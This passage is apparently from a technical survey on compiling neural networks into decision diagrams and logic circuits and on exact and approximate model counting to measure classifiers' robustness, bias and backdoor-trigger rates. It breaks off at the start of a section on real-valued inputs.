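Suppose compilation takes K seconds, a pass through the circuit takes q seconds, and a direct count takes c seconds. Compilation saves time if there are more than K / (c − q) queries. If compiling takes two hours, a pass 0.1 seconds and a direct count one minute, the break-even point is about 120 queries. Darwiche and Marquis similarly note that testing once whether a formula has a model would not justify compiling it.

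A direct counter is therefore the better choice for a single class probability. Computing Shapley scores for thousands of loan applicants, or expected predictions for a database full of incomplete records, easily involves enough queries to justify compiling the formula first. In *d-DNNF Modulo Theories*, queries on compiled circuits took far less time than fresh calls to a solver, and mostly less than calls to a solver that reused work from earlier queries.

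The analyst can sometimes reduce K by adding known observations to the formula before compiling it, as Chavira and Darwiche did for Bayesian networks. The resulting circuit covers only queries that share those observations. If all queries are about adult applicants, for example, the analyst can compile the classifier with age fixed to "adult" and still answer every query. If the observations differ from query to query, each query would need its own compilation, which would remove the advantage over direct counting.

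## Compiling whole networks: procedures, sizes and findings

Compilation often doesn't finish for neural networks, and a break-even calculation only matters if it does. The usual procedure compiles each neuron separately and then joins the results layer by layer. Single neurons are easy to compile if their weights have few digits, but compilers usually run out of time or memory when they join the neurons.

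### One neuron as a decision diagram

Once an OBDD has tested some of a neuron's inputs, the neuron's output depends only on the remaining inputs and how much they must contribute for the weighted sum to reach the threshold. Partial assignments that leave the same amount can therefore share a node. Chan and Darwiche used this fact to compile naive Bayes classifiers, and Shi and colleagues apply the same algorithm to neurons. For n inputs with arbitrary real weights, it produces an OBDD with order 2^(n/2) nodes in order n × 2^(n/2) steps.

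The exponent is n/2 instead of n because the diagram is narrow at both ends. After i tests there are at most 2^i partial assignments to tell apart, which is small near the top. The other n − i inputs can produce at most 2^(n−i) different sums, so the partial assignments fall into at most 2^(n−i) + 1 groups that behave differently, which is small near the bottom. The bound on a level's width is therefore largest in the middle, at about 2^(n/2) nodes. For a neuron that reads all 256 pixels of a 16 by 16 image, this is about 3 × 10^38, too large to show that the diagram can be built in practice.

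The bound is much better for whole-number weights, because the amount still needed is then also a whole number and can take only a limited number of values. Let W be the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. Shi and colleagues show that an OBDD with order nW nodes exists and takes order nW steps to build. The neuron from the earlier sections computes the same function as A + B − C ≥ 1, for which W = 4 and nW = 12. With the order A, B, C, the construction needs only four tests:

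| Test | Amount still needed | If the input is 1 | If the input is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | test B, needing 0 | test B, needing 1 |
| B | 0 | output 1 | test C, needing 0 |
| B | 1 | test C, needing 0 | output 0 |
| C | 0 | output 0 | output 1 |

If A and B are both 1, the amount still needed from −C is −1, which −C always reaches, so the diagram can stop. If both are 0, −C would have to reach 1, which is impossible. If exactly one is 1, the amount needed is 0, so both paths lead to the same test of C. The counting pass from the previous section gives 0.202 for this diagram too.

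A neuron with large weights can still have a small diagram. *A New Look at BDDs for Pseudo-Boolean Constraints* (2014) describes a family of conditions with large, unequal coefficients whose OBDDs have at most quadratic size under any variable order. A neuron with weights 33, 35, 39 and 47 and threshold 62 belongs to this family. Every subset of the weights has a different sum, but the neuron fires exactly when at least two of its four inputs are 1. The same paper also constructs threshold conditions whose OBDDs are exponentially large under every variable order.

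Binarized neurons never have this problem. A binarized neuron activates when at least k of its n literals are true, and *BDD4BNN* represents this condition as a grid of k × (n − k + 1) tests. The grid has 4 tests for the small neuron and 154,056 for a neuron with 784 inputs and k = 392.

### How many digits the weights can have

An analyst can turn real-valued weights into whole numbers by multiplying them by a constant and dropping the remaining decimals. To test how much precision this requires, Shi and colleagues trained single neurons with 256 inputs to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, using ten random seeds. The neurons classified about 97.8% of the test images correctly with one digit of precision and 98.6% with two. The OBDDs grew exponentially with the number of digits of precision, and with five digits all ten compilations ran out of memory. Averages over all 45 pairs of handwritten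 digits showed a similar pattern.

This growth is plausible because the bound nW increases about tenfold with each extra digit. Leaving aside the threshold, if all 256 weights had the largest value allowed, nW would be about 6.5 million with two digits and about 6.5 billion with five. The circuit represents the rounded neuron exactly.

Tang, Hatano and Takimoto (2023), in *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions*, build diagrams whose size depends on the neuron's margin instead of on digits. The margin ρ is the smallest distance between the weighted sum and the threshold over all inputs, divided by the sum of the absolute weights. The diagrams have order (n²/ρ⁴) × ln(1/ρ) nodes, so a neuron whose sum never comes close to the threshold has a small diagram. The algorithm adds one level at a time, picking a variable with a criterion from boosting, a machine-learning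 method that combines weak classifiers into a strong one. This avoids searching through the n! possible variable orders. The algorithm then merges nodes at which the neuron outputs 1 for similar shares of the inputs.

However, the algorithm has to go through all 2^n input combinations of the neuron, which is easy for a filter with nine input pixels but impossible for a neuron with 256. The diagrams can also test the same variable at more than one level, so they are not decomposable and the usual counting pass would give wrong results. Tang and colleagues therefore convert them into a Boolean circuit and, where a task requires it, into an SDD. They report smaller circuits for convolutional networks than the procedure of Shi and colleagues produced.

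### Why joining neurons is the hard step

Shi and colleagues connect the neurons' circuits the way the network connects its neurons. The combined circuit computes the network's output, but it is generally not a d-DNNF, because neurons in the same layer share inputs. The compiler then builds an SDD for every gate, working from the inputs to the output, as the previous section described.

A small example is a network whose hidden neurons are f from the table above and g = A ∨ B, and whose output neuron fires when g − f ≥ 1. The compiler negates the SDD for f and conjoins it with the SDD for g. The result is true exactly when f and g differ, which happens with probability 0.078, as found earlier.

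For larger networks, the combined circuit may have to track many neurons at once. After testing 50 inputs, the OBDD of a binarized neuron with 100 inputs needs at most 51 nodes at that level, one for each running total. If the network's output depends on five such neurons with different weights, the OBDD for the output may need a separate node for each combination of five running totals, up to 51^5 or about 345 million.

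The actual number can be far lower, because some combinations never occur and others lead to the same output for every continuation. How many merge depends on the trained weights. In the worst case, as discussed in the previous section, a binarized network has no small circuit. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (2021) examines nine queries used to explain decisions and shows that all are tractable for decision trees but none for binarized networks.

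### The UCLA study of handwritten digits

Shi and colleagues, at the University of California, Los Angeles, compiled convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at many positions in an image. They used 16 by 16 images of handwritten digits from the USPS dataset, converted to black and white, and trained each network to tell two digits apart. The networks have three layers:

- A 3 by 3 filter, moved two pixels at a time, produces a 7 by 7 grid.
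- A 2 by 2 filter, also moved two steps at a time, turns this into a 3 by 3 grid.
- A single neuron combines the nine values into the output.

Shi and colleagues trained the networks with sigmoid activations, which give values between 0 and 1, and then replaced the sigmoids with step functions so that every neuron outputs 0 or 1. The compiled circuits are exact for the step-function networks. They do not state whether they measured the accuracies before or after this replacement.

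The network for 0 versus 1 had an accuracy of 98.74%, and its SDD had 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges. That is small for a function with 2^256 possible inputs, and the architecture probably explains much of it. With one filter per layer, the network has 49 + 9 + 1 = 59 neurons, each with at most nine inputs. Each value in the 3 by 3 grid depends on only 25 pixels, and neighbouring values share one row or column of five pixels. The 2 by 2 filter also skips the last row and column of the 7 by 7 grid, so the output can depend on at most 13 × 13 = 169 of the 256 pixels. Consistent with this, Shi and colleagues found that many pixels along the right and bottom borders do not affect the output.

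The circuit also showed that the network had learned little about the shapes of digits. For one test image of a 0, three white pixels guaranteed the output "0" whatever the other 253 pixels were. Shi and colleagues filled in the other pixels to make the image look like a 1, and the network still labelled it 0. If all images are equally likely, one in eight has these three pixels white, so the network outputs "0" with probability at least 1/8.

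Most pixels influenced the label in only one direction. Turning such a pixel on can change the label from 0 to 1, say, but never from 1 to 0. One of the nine values in the second layer had no effect on the output. Finding unused or one-directional inputs is computationally hard for a network in general, but for an SDD it takes time polynomial in the SDD's size.

### Average robustness over all images

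For 1 versus 2, Shi and colleagues trained two networks with the same architecture but different random seeds and compared their robustness. The robustness of an image is the smallest number of pixel flips that changes its label.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| SDD nodes | 1,298 | 203 |
| Average robustness over all 2^256 images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Average robustness over test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |
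| Highest robustness of any image | 27 | 13 |

The algorithm computes the average robustness over all images by grouping them by robustness, without listing them. Let h1 be the network's function f, which is true for images with output 1. The next function, h2, is true for images that keep output 1 when any single pixel changes. To build h2, the algorithm makes two copies of h1 for each pixel, one with the pixel fixed to 1 and one with it fixed to 0, and joins all the copies with AND. Applying the same operation to h2 gives h3, which is true for images that keep output 1 after any two flips, and so on. The images with robustness exactly k are the models of hk that are not models of the next function. The algorithm counts them, multiplies the count by k and adds up the results. It stops when the next function has no models. A second run on ¬f covers the images with output 0.

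On the small neuron, h1 has four models. Of these, only A=1, B=1, C=0 keeps its output after any single flip, so h2 has one model and h3 has none. Three inputs therefore have robustness 1 and one has robustness 2, for a total of 5. The four inputs with output 0 also total 5, so the average is 10/8 = 1.25. With weighted counts in place of the counts, the same circuits can give the average under another distribution of independent inputs. With the probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for A, B and C, the average is 1.23.

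For 256 pixels, each round joins 512 circuits, and Network 1 needs 27 rounds before the functions have no models left, so the repeated ANDs could take exponential time. Shi and colleagues also prove that the average is hard to compute in general, by showing that a method for computing it could also count the models of an arbitrary CNF. The calculation was feasible for these two networks because their SDDs are small.

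The robustness of a single image is much easier to compute from an OBDD, because it is the length of the shortest path to the opposite output. A branch that agrees with the image has length zero, and the other branch has length one because it requires a flip. Finding the shortest path takes time linear in the size of the diagram.

Network 1 is more robust on both averages. Its average falls from almost 12 flips over all images to fewer than 5 over test images. The average over all images mostly describes random static, and Tang and colleagues consider it not practically meaningful and average over a sample instead. The lower, test-image averages are more useful for judging how easily an attacker could alter a handwritten digit. Accuracy is also a poor guide to robustness here, since the two networks' test accuracies differ by only 1.25 percentage points.

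### Ten digits, block by block

*BDD4BNN* (2021) presents a tool of the same name for binarized networks that sort images into ten classes. A block is a layer of binarized neurons together with its normalization. The tool builds the BDD as follows:

1. It builds a BDD for the input region, which contains either all inputs or those within a chosen Hamming distance of an image.
2. It builds a BDD for each neuron in the first block, restricted to this region, and links it to a variable for the neuron's output.
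3. It joins the neurons' BDDs with AND. It handles each half of the block separately and then joins the halves, which was often about twice as fast as adding neurons one at a time.
4. It computes which combinations of outputs the block can produce. The BDD for the next block only has to cover these.
5. It combines the BDD for the next block with the one built so far and eliminates the variables that connect them. It repeats the last steps until it reaches the output block.
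6. For each class, it adds the comparisons with the other classes' scores. Ties go to the class that comes first.

The ten finished BDDs contain only input variables, so an ordinary model count is correct for each of them.

The experiments used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with images reduced to between 9 and 784 black-and-white pixels. Each compilation ran on one processor core with a limit of eight hours, on a machine with 128 GB of memory. Only five small networks were candidates for compilation over all inputs:

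| Network | Inputs | Hidden neurons per layer | Test accuracy | Time | BDD nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 9 | 20 | 12.23% | about 0 s | 288 |
| P2 | 16 | 32 | 28.63% | 0.78 s | 18,864 |
| P3 | 16 | 64, 32 | 25.14% | 28 s | 17,636 |
| P4 | 36 | 15, 10 | 27.12% | 3 hours | 153 million |
| P5 | 64 | 10 | 49.16% | over 8 hours | none |

Random guessing among ten digits is right about 10% of the time, so none of the networks that compiled is a useful classifier. P2 and P3 have only 2^16 = 65,536 possible inputs, so an analyst could run the network on each of them. P4 is the only one in the group for which compilation saves much computation, because it has about 69 billion possible inputs.

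The tool handled larger networks when the region contained only images within a small Hamming distance r of a given image. The table shows results for ten images per network.

| Network | Inputs | Hidden neurons per layer | Test accuracy | Average time, r = 4 | Failures out of 10, r = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P6 | 100 | 50 | 73.25% | 109 s | 5 |
| P7 | 100 | 100 | 75.16% | 653 s | 10 |
| P8 | 100 | 50, 20 | 71.10% | 45 s | 1 |
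| P9 | 100 | 100, 50 | 77.37% | 1,429 s | 10 |
| P10 | 100 | 50, 30, 30 | 80.63% | 101 s | 5 |
| P11 | 784 | 30, 50, 50, 50 | 88.23% | 6.6 s | 0 |
| P12 | 784 | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 86.95% | 17 s | 1 |

All failures of P7 and P9 at r = 6 were caused by running out of memory, and all other failures by running out of time. Layer width mattered more than the number of layers. Doubling the hidden layer from 50 to 100 neurons made compilation at r = 4 about six times slower, whereas P8, which adds a second layer to P6, compiled faster than P6.

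These times are less impressive for the networks with 100 inputs, because only about 4.1 million images lie within distance 4 of a given 100-pixel image. A program that classifies more than about 6,300 images per second could get the exact count for P7 sooner by trying them all. For the 784-pixel networks, there are 15.7 billion images within distance 4 and about 3 × 10^14 within distance 6. Compiling P11 for distance 6 took 238 seconds on average, far less time than enumeration would take.

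The networks with the most inputs probably compiled so quickly because more of their neurons are constant throughout the region. Six flips can change a neuron's number of true literals by at most six. If the number starts further than that from the threshold, the neuron's output can't change, and the BDD doesn't have to represent it. This should happen more often with 784 inputs than with 100, because the numbers are more spread out.

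For eight of the ten test images, P11 correctly labels every image within six flips, so the probability of an error is zero under any input distribution confined to that neighbourhood. P11 misclassifies one of the other two images before any flips, and it changes the label of the other for more than 3% of the images within one flip. *BDD4BNN* also reports that compiling and counting was 5 to 1,340 times as fast as using an approximate counter.

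### Larger networks since 2021

These sizes were reached in 2020 and 2021, and later work has mostly made compilation faster without reaching larger networks. An earlier method learned the BDD by querying the network and took 403 seconds for a network with 64 inputs and five hidden neurons at r = 6, while *BDD4BNN* needed about 3 seconds for the larger P5. In *Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) extended *BDD4BNN* to use several processor cores. Running the BDD operations and the encoding of each block in parallel made compilation significantly faster, but building the whole network in parallel did not. They also added experiments on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. The largest networks they report still have 784 inputs, four internal blocks and 200 hidden neurons, the same as P12.

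*Efficient Computation of Shap Explanation Scores for Neural Network Classifiers* (2023) compiled a binarized network into a deterministic and decomposable circuit to compute Shapley scores, and found this vastly faster than computing them directly on the network. In 2025, Meel and co-authors still described existing methods for analysing binarized networks as either limited in scale or too error-prone to give reliable results.

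Large networks built from logic gates are still hard to analyse, even though their hidden layers have no weighted sums. When Kresse and colleagues searched such networks for violations on the German Credit dataset, only the search on a network with 150 gates per layer finished within eight hours. Searching for a single violation is usually easier than compiling the whole function.

### What decides whether a network compiles

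The number of inputs is a poor predictor of whether a network will compile. The UCLA networks compiled over all 256 of their inputs, while P5, which has 64 inputs and ten hidden neurons, did not compile over all of its inputs. The difference probably comes from how the neurons are connected. Every first-layer neuron in P5 takes all 64 inputs, so the compiler has to track ten sums over the same variables. P5 also distinguishes ten classes. In the UCLA networks, each neuron takes its inputs from a small patch, and the patches barely overlap.

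Circuit size also depends on the function that a network learns, so an analyst cannot predict it from the architecture alone. The two UCLA networks for 1 versus 2 have the same architecture, but one network's SDD has more than six times as many nodes as the other's. It can therefore be worth training several networks and compiling each. The network with the smaller circuit was less accurate and less robust, but two networks are too few to establish a pattern.

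Restricting the inputs helps when it makes many neurons constant, as it seems to do for P11. However, the circuit then covers only one neighbourhood, not the whole input distribution.

How much accuracy a network loses depends on which restriction makes it small enough to compile. The single neurons had 98.6% accuracy with weights rounded to two digits, and rounding to one digit lowered it by about another 0.8 percentage points. Shrinking the images reduced accuracy far more. The networks that *BDD4BNN* compiled over all inputs used images of at most 36 pixels and classified fewer than 29% of the digits correctly. Even P11, which used all 784 pixels, reached only 88.23% on a dataset where ordinary networks exceed 99%. These figures don't isolate the loss from making a network compilable, because image size, binarization and the number of neurons changed together. Measuring that loss would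 require training networks of similar design on the same images with and without a limit on circuit size.

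## Counting directly when only one number is needed

Many of the networks in the previous section failed to compile because the circuit became too large. An analyst who wants a single probability can use an exact counter to compute it from the formula, without compiling a circuit. Approximate counters return an estimate with an (ε, δ) guarantee and can often handle formulas on which exact counters time out.

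### How an exact counter works

Most exact counters run the same search as a top-down compiler but store numbers instead of gates. Take a chain of four clauses:

(x1 ∨ x2) ∧ (x2 ∨ x3) ∧ (x3 ∨ x4) ∧ (x4 ∨ x5).

1. The counter branches on x1. If x1 is false, x2 must be true, and (x3 ∨ x4) ∧ (x4 ∨ x5) remains. The counter finds that this part has 5 models and stores the result in a cache.
2. If x1 is true, the last three clauses remain, and the counter branches on x2. If x2 is true, the remaining part is again (x3 ∨ x4) ∧ (x4 ∨ x5), so the counter takes the 5 from the cache.
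3. If x2 is false, x3 must be true, and x4 ∨ x5 remains, which has 3 models.
4. The total is 5 + 5 + 3 = 13.

A chain of the same kind with 100 variables has about 9 × 10^20 models, but the counter solves only about 100 different subproblems because it caches their results. This search would take exponentially many steps without the cache.

The counter also splits the formula into components that share no variables, as a compiler does, and multiplies their counts. If it starts with x3, setting x3 to true leaves x1 ∨ x2 and x4 ∨ x5, which together have 3 × 3 = 9 models. Setting x3 to false leaves 4 models, so the total is again 13.

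Weights hardly change the procedure. The counter multiplies each branch's count by the weights of the literals it has set, and a free variable contributes a factor equal to the sum of its two weights instead of 2. The cache only saves time, so a counter can delete old entries when memory runs short, but a compiler has to keep every gate in the finished circuit.

Lai and colleagues sort exact counters into three families. Cachet, sharpSAT and Ganak search as described above and learn clauses. When a branch leads to a contradiction, they derive a new clause from the causes of the contradiction, which prevents it from recurring elsewhere in the search. D4 and ExactMC compile the formula and count on the circuit. ADDMC eliminates variables one at a time. Ganak has a small chance of error, so its developers call it a "probabilistic exact" counter. It identifies cached components by short hash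 codes, and two different components could in rare cases have the same code.

To count the chain by elimination, we start with x1, which occurs only in the first clause. Summing over its two values replaces that clause with a table that gives 2 if x2 is true and 1 if it is false. Multiplying this table by the second clause and summing over x2 gives 3 if x3 is true and 2 if it is false. Repeating the step gives 5 and 3 for x4, then 8 and 5 for x5, which add up to a count of 13. ADDMC stores such tables as decision diagrams with numbers at the leaves.

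Lai and colleagues extended this method to pseudo-Boolean constraints. On three groups of benchmarks, their counter solved more problems than SharpSAT-TD, ExactMC, D4 and ADDMC, which needed the constraints translated to CNF. Elimination is likely to be less useful for densely connected networks. If every first-layer neuron takes every pixel as input, eliminating the first pixel requires multiplying the diagrams of all those neurons at once.

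### Approximate counting with random constraints

People often estimate the size of a large population by counting a random fraction of it and scaling up. This is difficult for a formula's models because there is no list of them to draw from. Hashing-based counters avoid the need for a list by adding random constraints to the formula, each of which about half of its models satisfy.

The constraints are XOR constraints. Each requires the number of true variables in a chosen set to be odd, or to be even. For example, x2 ⊕ x5 = 0 holds when x2 and x5 have the same value. The counter includes each variable with probability 1/2 and picks odd or even at random. Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi, in *Approximate Model Counting*, describe the general algorithm:

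1. Choose a threshold based on ε. If the formula has fewer models than the threshold, list them all and return the exact count.
2. Otherwise, add random XOR constraints until the number of remaining models falls below the threshold. To count them, a SAT solver finds one model at a time, and the counter adds a clause that excludes it.
3. If n models remain after m constraints, record the estimate n × 2^m.
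4. Repeat with new random constraints and return the median of the estimates.

The table shows three runs on the chain of five variables, which has 13 models, with a threshold of 5.

| Run | First constraint | Models left | Second constraint | Models left | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x1 ⊕ x3 ⊕ x4 = 1 | 7 | x2 ⊕ x5 = 0 | 4 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| 2 | x2 ⊕ x3 ⊕ x5 = 0 | 6 | x1 ⊕ x4 = 0 | 3 | 3 × 4 = 12 |
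| 3 | x1 ⊕ x2 = 1 | 8 | x4 = 0 | 2 | 2 × 4 = 8 |

The median is 12. The spread is wide because so few models remain at the end of each run. Any given model satisfies a random constraint with probability 1/2, and for two different models these events are independent, however similar the models are. So if μ models remain on average, the variance of that number is less than μ and its standard deviation is less than √μ. When μ = 100, the standard deviation is less than 10% of the average. Halving the relative error ε requires about four times as many remaining models, so the threshold has to grow as 1/ε².

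Let N be the true count and c the estimate. The (ε, δ) guarantee is

P( N/(1 + ε) ≤ c ≤ (1 + ε) × N ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability is over the counter's random constraints, not the classifier's inputs. With the common setting of ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, the counter's estimate is off by more than a factor of 1.8 in at most 20% of runs. If the counter returned 0.202 for the neuron, the true probability would lie between 0.112 and 0.364, unless this was one of those runs.

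The repetitions reduce δ. Chakraborty and colleagues report that a single run of ApproxMC, the best-known counter of this kind, misses the permitted range with probability at most 0.36. The median of nine runs misses only if at least five runs do, which has probability at most 0.19. Reducing this to 0.01 takes about 65 runs. For n variables, ApproxMC calls the SAT solver on the order of log n × (1/ε²) × log(1/δ) times. The log n factor comes from searching for the right number of constraints, m. Each run adds new constraints to the previous ones, so the number of models never rises and the counter doesn't have to try every m.

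Each call can still take a long time, because long XOR constraints slow SAT solvers down. A constraint contains on average half the variables it is drawn from, so for a classifier it should be drawn only from the inputs. With 100 input pixels and a million auxiliary variables, this shortens the average constraint from about half a million variables to 50. ApproxMC's solver, CryptoMiniSat, also simplifies the XOR constraints by elimination, as a system of linear equations. Chakraborty and colleagues state that in 2019 the best approximate counters could solve problems with half a million variables in under two hours, with an error of at most a factor of 1.8 and 99% confidence.

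### Reducing weighted counts to unweighted ones

The random constraints treat all models alike, so the method as described works only if all inputs are equally likely. One way to handle unequal probabilities is to give likelier inputs more models. Suppose a variable x is true with probability k/ℓ, where k and ℓ are whole numbers. The analyst adds enough new variables to write ℓ different values in binary and requires that

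- if x is true, the new variables take one of k permitted values
- if x is false, they take one of ℓ − k permitted values.

Chakraborty and colleagues describe compact formulas, called chain formulas, that express such conditions. For the neuron from the earlier sections, the probabilities of A, B and C are 1/10, 1/5 and 3/10:

| Input on which the neuron fires | Models after the reduction |
|---|---|
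| A=1, B=0, C=0 | 1 × 4 × 7 = 28 |
| A=0, B=1, C=0 | 9 × 1 × 7 = 63 |
| A=1, B=1, C=0 | 1 × 1 × 7 = 7 |
| A=1, B=1, C=1 | 1 × 1 × 3 = 3 |

The total is 101, and dividing it by 10 × 5 × 10 = 500 gives 0.202. The reduction is exact, so an approximate counter applied to the new formula has the same (ε, δ) guarantee for the weighted count.

The drawback of the reduction is the number of variables it adds. It adds 4 + 3 + 4 = 11 for the neuron's three inputs, and ten per pixel, or 7,840, for 784 pixels with probabilities in multiples of 1/1024. The inputs don't determine the values of these variables, so the random constraints have to include them, and the average constraint grows from 392 variables to 4,312. Chakraborty and colleagues name such long constraints as an obstacle to larger weighted problems. Exact counters don't need the extra variables because they multiply by the weights directly.

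A second reduction groups models by weight. It counts the models with weight at least 1, at least 1/2, at least 1/4 and so on, and uses these counts to calculate the total with every weight rounded down to a power of two. The neuron's four weights, 0.126, 0.056, 0.014 and 0.006, round down to 1/8, 1/32, 1/128 and 1/256. The rounded weights sum to 0.168, so the true value lies between 0.168 and 0.336. The method needs one count for each power of two, nine in this example. The condition on the weight is a pseudo-Boolean constraint, and Chakraborty and colleagues note a lack of solvers that can combine clauses, pseudo-Boolean constraints and XOR constraints.

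### Robustness, bias and planted triggers

Baluta and colleagues were the first to use approximate counting on binarized networks at a substantial scale. They trained 84 networks with one to three hidden layers and between 6,280 and 51,410 parameters. Some classify handwritten digits, reduced to 10 by 10 black-and-white pixels, and others use 66 binary features of a census record to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

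The networks and queries gave 1,056 formulas, the largest with about 3.5 million variables and 6.2 million clauses. Encoding a network took at most a minute. The counter, a version of ApproxMC with ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, had one processor core, 4 GB of memory and 24 hours per formula. It finished 1,025 formulas (97.1%). Of the 31 failures, 27 came from the largest architecture. The running time did not depend noticeably on how many satisfying assignments a formula had, whereas sampling takes longer for rarer events.

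For robustness, Baluta and colleagues took 30 test images and counted how many altered copies each network misclassified.

| Hidden neurons per layer | Test accuracy | Misclassified, up to 2 flips | Misclassified, exactly 5 flips | Timeouts at 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76% | 11.10% | 22.27% | 0 of 30 |
| 50, 20 | 79% | 15.63% | 27.91% | 0 of 30 |
| 100, 50 | 80% | 10.25% | 24.04% | 4 of 30 |
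| 200, 100, 100 | 88% | 13.15% | 38.70% | 17 of 30 |

The most accurate network has the highest error rate at five flips, but this rate is presumably an average over only the 13 images for which counting finished. If the harder formulas belong to unusually robust or fragile images, the average over all 30 could be quite different.

They also retrained the networks on deliberately altered images, a common defence. In 11 of 16 comparisons, the retrained network misclassified more altered images than the original. This agrees with earlier claims that binarized networks are more robust without such training. But 15 of the 16 differences are smaller than a factor of 1.8, too small for the guarantee alone to establish which network is better. Exact counts would have been easy to compute, because only 5,051 images lie within two pixel flips of a 100-pixel image.

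The census networks changed their prediction for about 19% of all possible records when only marital status, gender or race changed. The direction of the bias varied between networks trained on the same data, so the result for one network is weak evidence about another. In the network with a single hidden layer, changing "female" to "male" raised the predicted income for 9.13% of records and lowered it for 2.07%. In the largest network, the same change raised it for 5.84% and lowered it for 10.19%.

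The counter's errors are probably far smaller in practice than the permitted factor of 1.8. For the bias figures, it separately estimated the shares of records whose prediction rises, falls or stays the same for each network and attribute. The true shares add up to 100%, and the twelve sums of the estimates lie between 98.4% and 103.1%. Reducing ε from 0.8 to 0.1 on three of the formulas also changed the counts by no more than about 10%, but counting took 16 times as long on average.

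For planted triggers, the counter estimated what fraction of all possible images containing the trigger received the attacker's label. In one network, the trigger worked on 77.70% of test images but on only 0.19% of all possible images containing it. The trigger therefore worked on images that look like digits, but hardly at all on random static. An attacker who wants to fool a digit reader would care about the rate on test images.

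Enumeration or random sampling could have produced most of these results. Each robustness query concerns at most about 75 million images, so a program that classifies 900 images per second could check all the images for one query in a day and return an exact number. The bias and trigger queries cover up to 2^66 and 2^96 inputs respectively, which is too many to enumerate. But most of the shares are between 1% and 90%, so a few thousand random inputs would estimate them well. Even for the trigger that worked on 0.19% of images, 10,000 random images would contain about 19 successes. Approximate counting has a clear advantage when the event is much rarer than this and the input space is too large to enumerate.

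### Native neuron constraints and certified results

Yang and colleagues sped up approximate counting by encoding each neuron as a single constraint, using the native format from the section on encoding. For each neuron, their solver tracks how many literals are true and how many are still undecided. It also handles ordinary clauses and XOR constraints alongside them, so it can replace the SAT solver inside ApproxMC.

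One study compared several counters on 960 robustness queries from the benchmark by Baluta and colleagues. Each counter had 5,000 seconds and 4 GB of memory per query.

| Counter | Result | Input format | Queries finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBCount | exact | pseudo-Boolean | 0 |
| Ganak | exact | CNF | 424 |
| ApproxMC | approximate | CNF | 770 |
| ApproxMC-PB | approximate | pseudo-Boolean | 816 |
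| ApproxMC-BNN | approximate | native neuron constraints | 868 |

All the approximate counters used ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2. Switching from exact to approximate counting made the largest difference, adding 346 queries on the same CNF format. Changing the format from CNF to native constraints added another 98. PBCount's failure is consistent with the problem described above for elimination. PBCount combines decision diagrams, as the counter by Lai and colleagues does, and every first-layer neuron in these networks reads the same 100 pixels.

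The table ranks the counters but doesn't show that these queries require a counter. The number 960 matches the 480 queries on the original networks plus the 480 on the retrained ones. If these are the same queries, 600 of them concern only 5,051 images each. A program that classifies about 15,000 images per second could check even the largest neighbourhoods, which have 75 million images, within the same time limit. That speed is realistic on an ordinary processor for binarized networks of this size.

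Yang and colleagues also produced certificates, files that let a separate program check each result. A certificate records how many XOR constraints the counter added and which models it found after adding them. The checker confirms that each listed model satisfies the formula. The solver then writes a step-by-step proof that no further models exist, and a proof checker verifies it. The proof checker is formally verified down to its machine code.

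The certificate shows that the counter carried out its steps correctly for the random constraints it used. A separate machine-checked proof shows that these steps give the (ε, δ) guarantee if the constraints are truly random. The result is still an estimate, and the certificate can't rule out an unlucky draw or a faulty random number generator. It also can't reveal a mistake in translating the network into the formula, because it starts from the formula.

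With checking included, the native version finished 827 of the 960 queries, while the CNF version finished only 41. The CNF version completed the counting for 663 queries, so most of its failures came from checking. Each certificate must list the value of every variable in every model, and the CNF encoding adds a huge number of auxiliary variables. On the queries that both versions finished, the native one was 218 times as fast on average.

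For 125 of the queries, no altered image is misclassified. The solver can prove that these counts are zero without using random constraints, so the results are exact. The native solver and its checker certified 124 of these cases within the time limits, compared with 77 for the best CNF tools and 67 for the pseudo-Boolean ones.

Certification also exposed a bug in the new solver. If the small neuron's output is false, fewer than two of A, B and ¬C are true, so at least two of ¬A, ¬B and C are true. The solver rewrites the constraint this way so that it can always use the same "at least" rule. It must then track the negated literals, but the faulty code kept tracking the original ones. Its running totals were therefore wrong, and it could force variables to values that the constraint didn't require. Yang and colleagues say the bug would have been hard to find with conventional testing. In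 a counter, such a bug could remove valid models and make the result too low without any warning.

### Choosing a method

The experiments suggest trying the simplest methods first:

1. If the condition leaves fewer than about 10 billion inputs, run the classifier on all of them. At a million inputs per second this takes less than three hours. It gives an exact answer and needs no encoding.
2. If the event is common and an estimate is good enough, draw random inputs.
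3. If the same classifier has to answer many queries, try to compile it.
4. For a single query, run an exact counter with a time limit, especially if the inputs have unequal probabilities.
5. If the exact counter runs out of time, use an approximate counter, preferably one that accepts the neurons' constraints directly.

Approximate counts also become less reliable when they are divided or subtracted. A conditional probability is a ratio of two counts. If each count is within a factor of 1.8 of its true value with probability 80%, the ratio is only guaranteed to be within a factor of 1.8² = 3.24 with probability at least 60%. Subtraction is worse, because the errors can be much larger than the difference. If two classifiers f and g each output 1 for about 20% of inputs and disagree on 0.1%, subtracting separate estimates would not reliably detect the disagreement. The analyst should instead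 write "f and g disagree" as one formula and count its models.

When an estimate is only guaranteed to be within some factor of the true count, it is better to count errors than correct answers. If a classifier is right on 99% of inputs, an estimate within a factor of 1.8 could put its accuracy as low as 55%. Counting the 1% of errors with the same guarantee gives an estimated error rate between 0.56% and 1.8%. A later section discusses how far this relative precision helps with extremely small probabilities.

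## Real-valued inputs and ReLU networks

Wages, temperatures and sensor readings are real numbers. The earlier methods need Boolean inputs, so they can only handle such features by rounding them or dividing them into intervals. A space of real-valued inputs has infinitely many points, so no program can count the ones that receive a given label. Weighted model integration (WMI) instead computes their total probability by dividing the space into regions where the classifier has a simple form and integrating over each one. When a network has too many regions for exact integration, related methods compute sound bounds on the probability.

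### From sums to integrals

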